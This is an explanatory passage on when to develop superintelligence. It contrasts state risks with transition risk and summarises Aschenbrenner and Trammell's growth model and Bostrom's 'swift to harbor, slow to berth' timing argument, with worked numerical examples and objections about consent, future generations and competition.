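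The earlier comparison of a repair with doing nothing multiplied each yearly rate by time because it was adding up state risks, which accumulate the longer a situation lasts. Superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost everything, might prevent other disasters and so shorten our exposure to several state risks. But creating it would carry a step risk, a perhaps very large one-time risk from the transition itself.

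Suppose state risks total 0.1 per cent a year. Suppose also that a careful transition to superintelligence would take ten years and carry a 5 per cent step risk, while a hurried one would take five years and carry a 15 per cent step risk. The careful transition adds 0.5 percentage points of state risk but removes 10 points of step risk. Hurrying would be safer only if state risks exceeded about 2 per cent a year.

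Bostrom thinks natural state risks are small because humanity has survived them for more than 100,000 years. Humanity has no such long record of surviving the dangers it creates, such as nuclear war. Someone who thinks nuclear war is likely therefore has more reason to hurry than someone who worries mainly about asteroids, provided that superintelligence would prevent wars.

The distinction between state risk and transition risk is less clear in practice. If AI develops gradually, with many models released over decades, the transition itself becomes a lasting state, and its risk accumulates over time like any other state risk. Extra time also makes the transition safer only if people use it to reduce the risk, so ten years with no safety research would be no safer than five.

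### Growth and existential risk

The economists Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell build a formal model of state risks in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). An existential risk is one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. In the model, the yearly chance of such a catastrophe rises as technology advances and falls as society gives up consumption for safety. As growth makes society richer, a planner chooses how much consumption to give up.

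In the model, faster growth could reduce the chance that a catastrophe ever happens for two reasons. One is that society spends less time at each dangerous level of technology. Suppose society must pass through three stages with yearly risks of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1 per cent before reaching safety. If each stage lasts 50 years, the risks add up to 0.25, which means a 22 per cent chance of catastrophe. If each lasts 25 years, the sum is 0.125 and the chance is 12 per cent. Acceleration still makes the near future more dangerous, because the faster society reaches the worst stage 25 years sooner. Stopping at the first stage would be worse in the long run, because a risk of 0.1 per cent a year adds up to an even chance of catastrophe within about 700 years.

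The other reason is that richer people are willing to pay more for safety, because an extra pound matters less to them while staying alive matters at least as much. Under one common assumption, doubling everyone's income cuts the value of an extra pound to a quarter of what it was. Society would then pay at least four times as much for the same reduction in risk, which is at least twice as large a share of its income. The yearly risk can therefore rise at first and later fall towards zero. Aschenbrenner and Trammell call this pattern an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve in the economics of inequality and pollution. Faster growth makes the safe period arrive sooner.

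This result is about speeding up the whole economy, so it gives little support to speeding up AI alone. If only AI sped up, dangerous abilities could arrive long before the wealth and knowledge needed to control them. Aschenbrenner and Trammell also recognise that acceleration can raise the total risk if technical change is itself dangerous, or if policy fails badly enough. In the three-stage example, each transition carries a 5 per cent risk at any speed. If going faster made each transition more dangerous, the benefit of spending less time in each stage could disappear.

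The assumption of a planner conflicts most with the two-developer game. A planner counts harm to everyone, while each developer counts only its own share and can gain at the other's expense. A wealthy society might want to spend heavily on safety and still fail to, because the companies that make the decisions would lose customers by doing so. Whether that amounts to the extreme policy failure that reverses the result depends on how much governments correct it. Even a very large budget may not buy safety in time if nobody knows how to control a superintelligence.

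### Bostrom's case for moving fairly soon

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. The condition is ageing and disease, which kill most of the roughly 170,000 people who die every day. He deliberately considers only the interests of people alive now, and assumes that a safe superintelligence could make them healthier and greatly extend their lives.

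If people kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, they would live about 1,400 years on average. Bostrom takes the average remaining life today to be about 40 years. A gamble on superintelligence then increases life expectancy as long as

(1 − chance of catastrophe) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any chance below about 97 per cent. That comparison is between launching now and never launching. Launching later, after more safety work, may be better than either.

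In a simplified version of the timing problem, the best launch date depends on how quickly safety research reduces the risk. About 0.75 per cent of the world's population dies each year. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 20 per cent and research reduces it by a tenth every year, waiting is worthwhile for ten years, until the chance falls to about 7 per cent. That wait raises a person's chance of living to see a good outcome from 80 to 86 per cent, even though about 7 per cent of people die during it. If research reduces the chance by only a hundredth every year, waiting loses more lives than it saves, and on this reasoning the launch should go ahead at once, with the risk still at 20 per cent.

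Bostrom's models also include how much life might improve, how much people prefer earlier benefits, and how strongly they dislike risking the years they have left. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Researchers can learn most about a system's dangers once it exists, so a month of delay then may be worth more than a year of delay beforehand. He warns that badly designed pauses could do more harm than good.

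The most important objection is that he leaves out future generations. If they count, a small reduction in the chance of extinction can outweigh a very long delay. Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that, for a utilitarian, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. The two papers are consistent because they answer the question for different groups of people. But a government that used only the later one would ignore nearly everyone who might ever live.

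People alive now would also disagree. In the simplified version, an 80-year-old with a 5 per cent chance of dying each year should want to launch immediately at a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe. A 20-year-old with a 0.1 per cent chance should want to wait nearly thirty years, if that chance stayed the same. An average hides this conflict. It also leaves out consent, which most surgeons seek before they operate. Many people might refuse a 20 per cent chance of death for everyone they know, whatever it did for their life expectancy.

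The results also depend on benefits that nobody has demonstrated. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life to 80 years instead of 1,400, the break-even chance of catastrophe would fall from 97 to 50 per cent. Ordinary medicine may improve in the meantime, and a safe superintelligence might benefit only its owners.

Competition would make Bostrom's plan especially hard to carry out. His pause comes when the model is ready and the reward for releasing it is highest, so each developer would have to believe its rivals were pausing too. The pause would also happen during internal deployment, when outsiders see least and the company's staff may already be using the model to build the next one.
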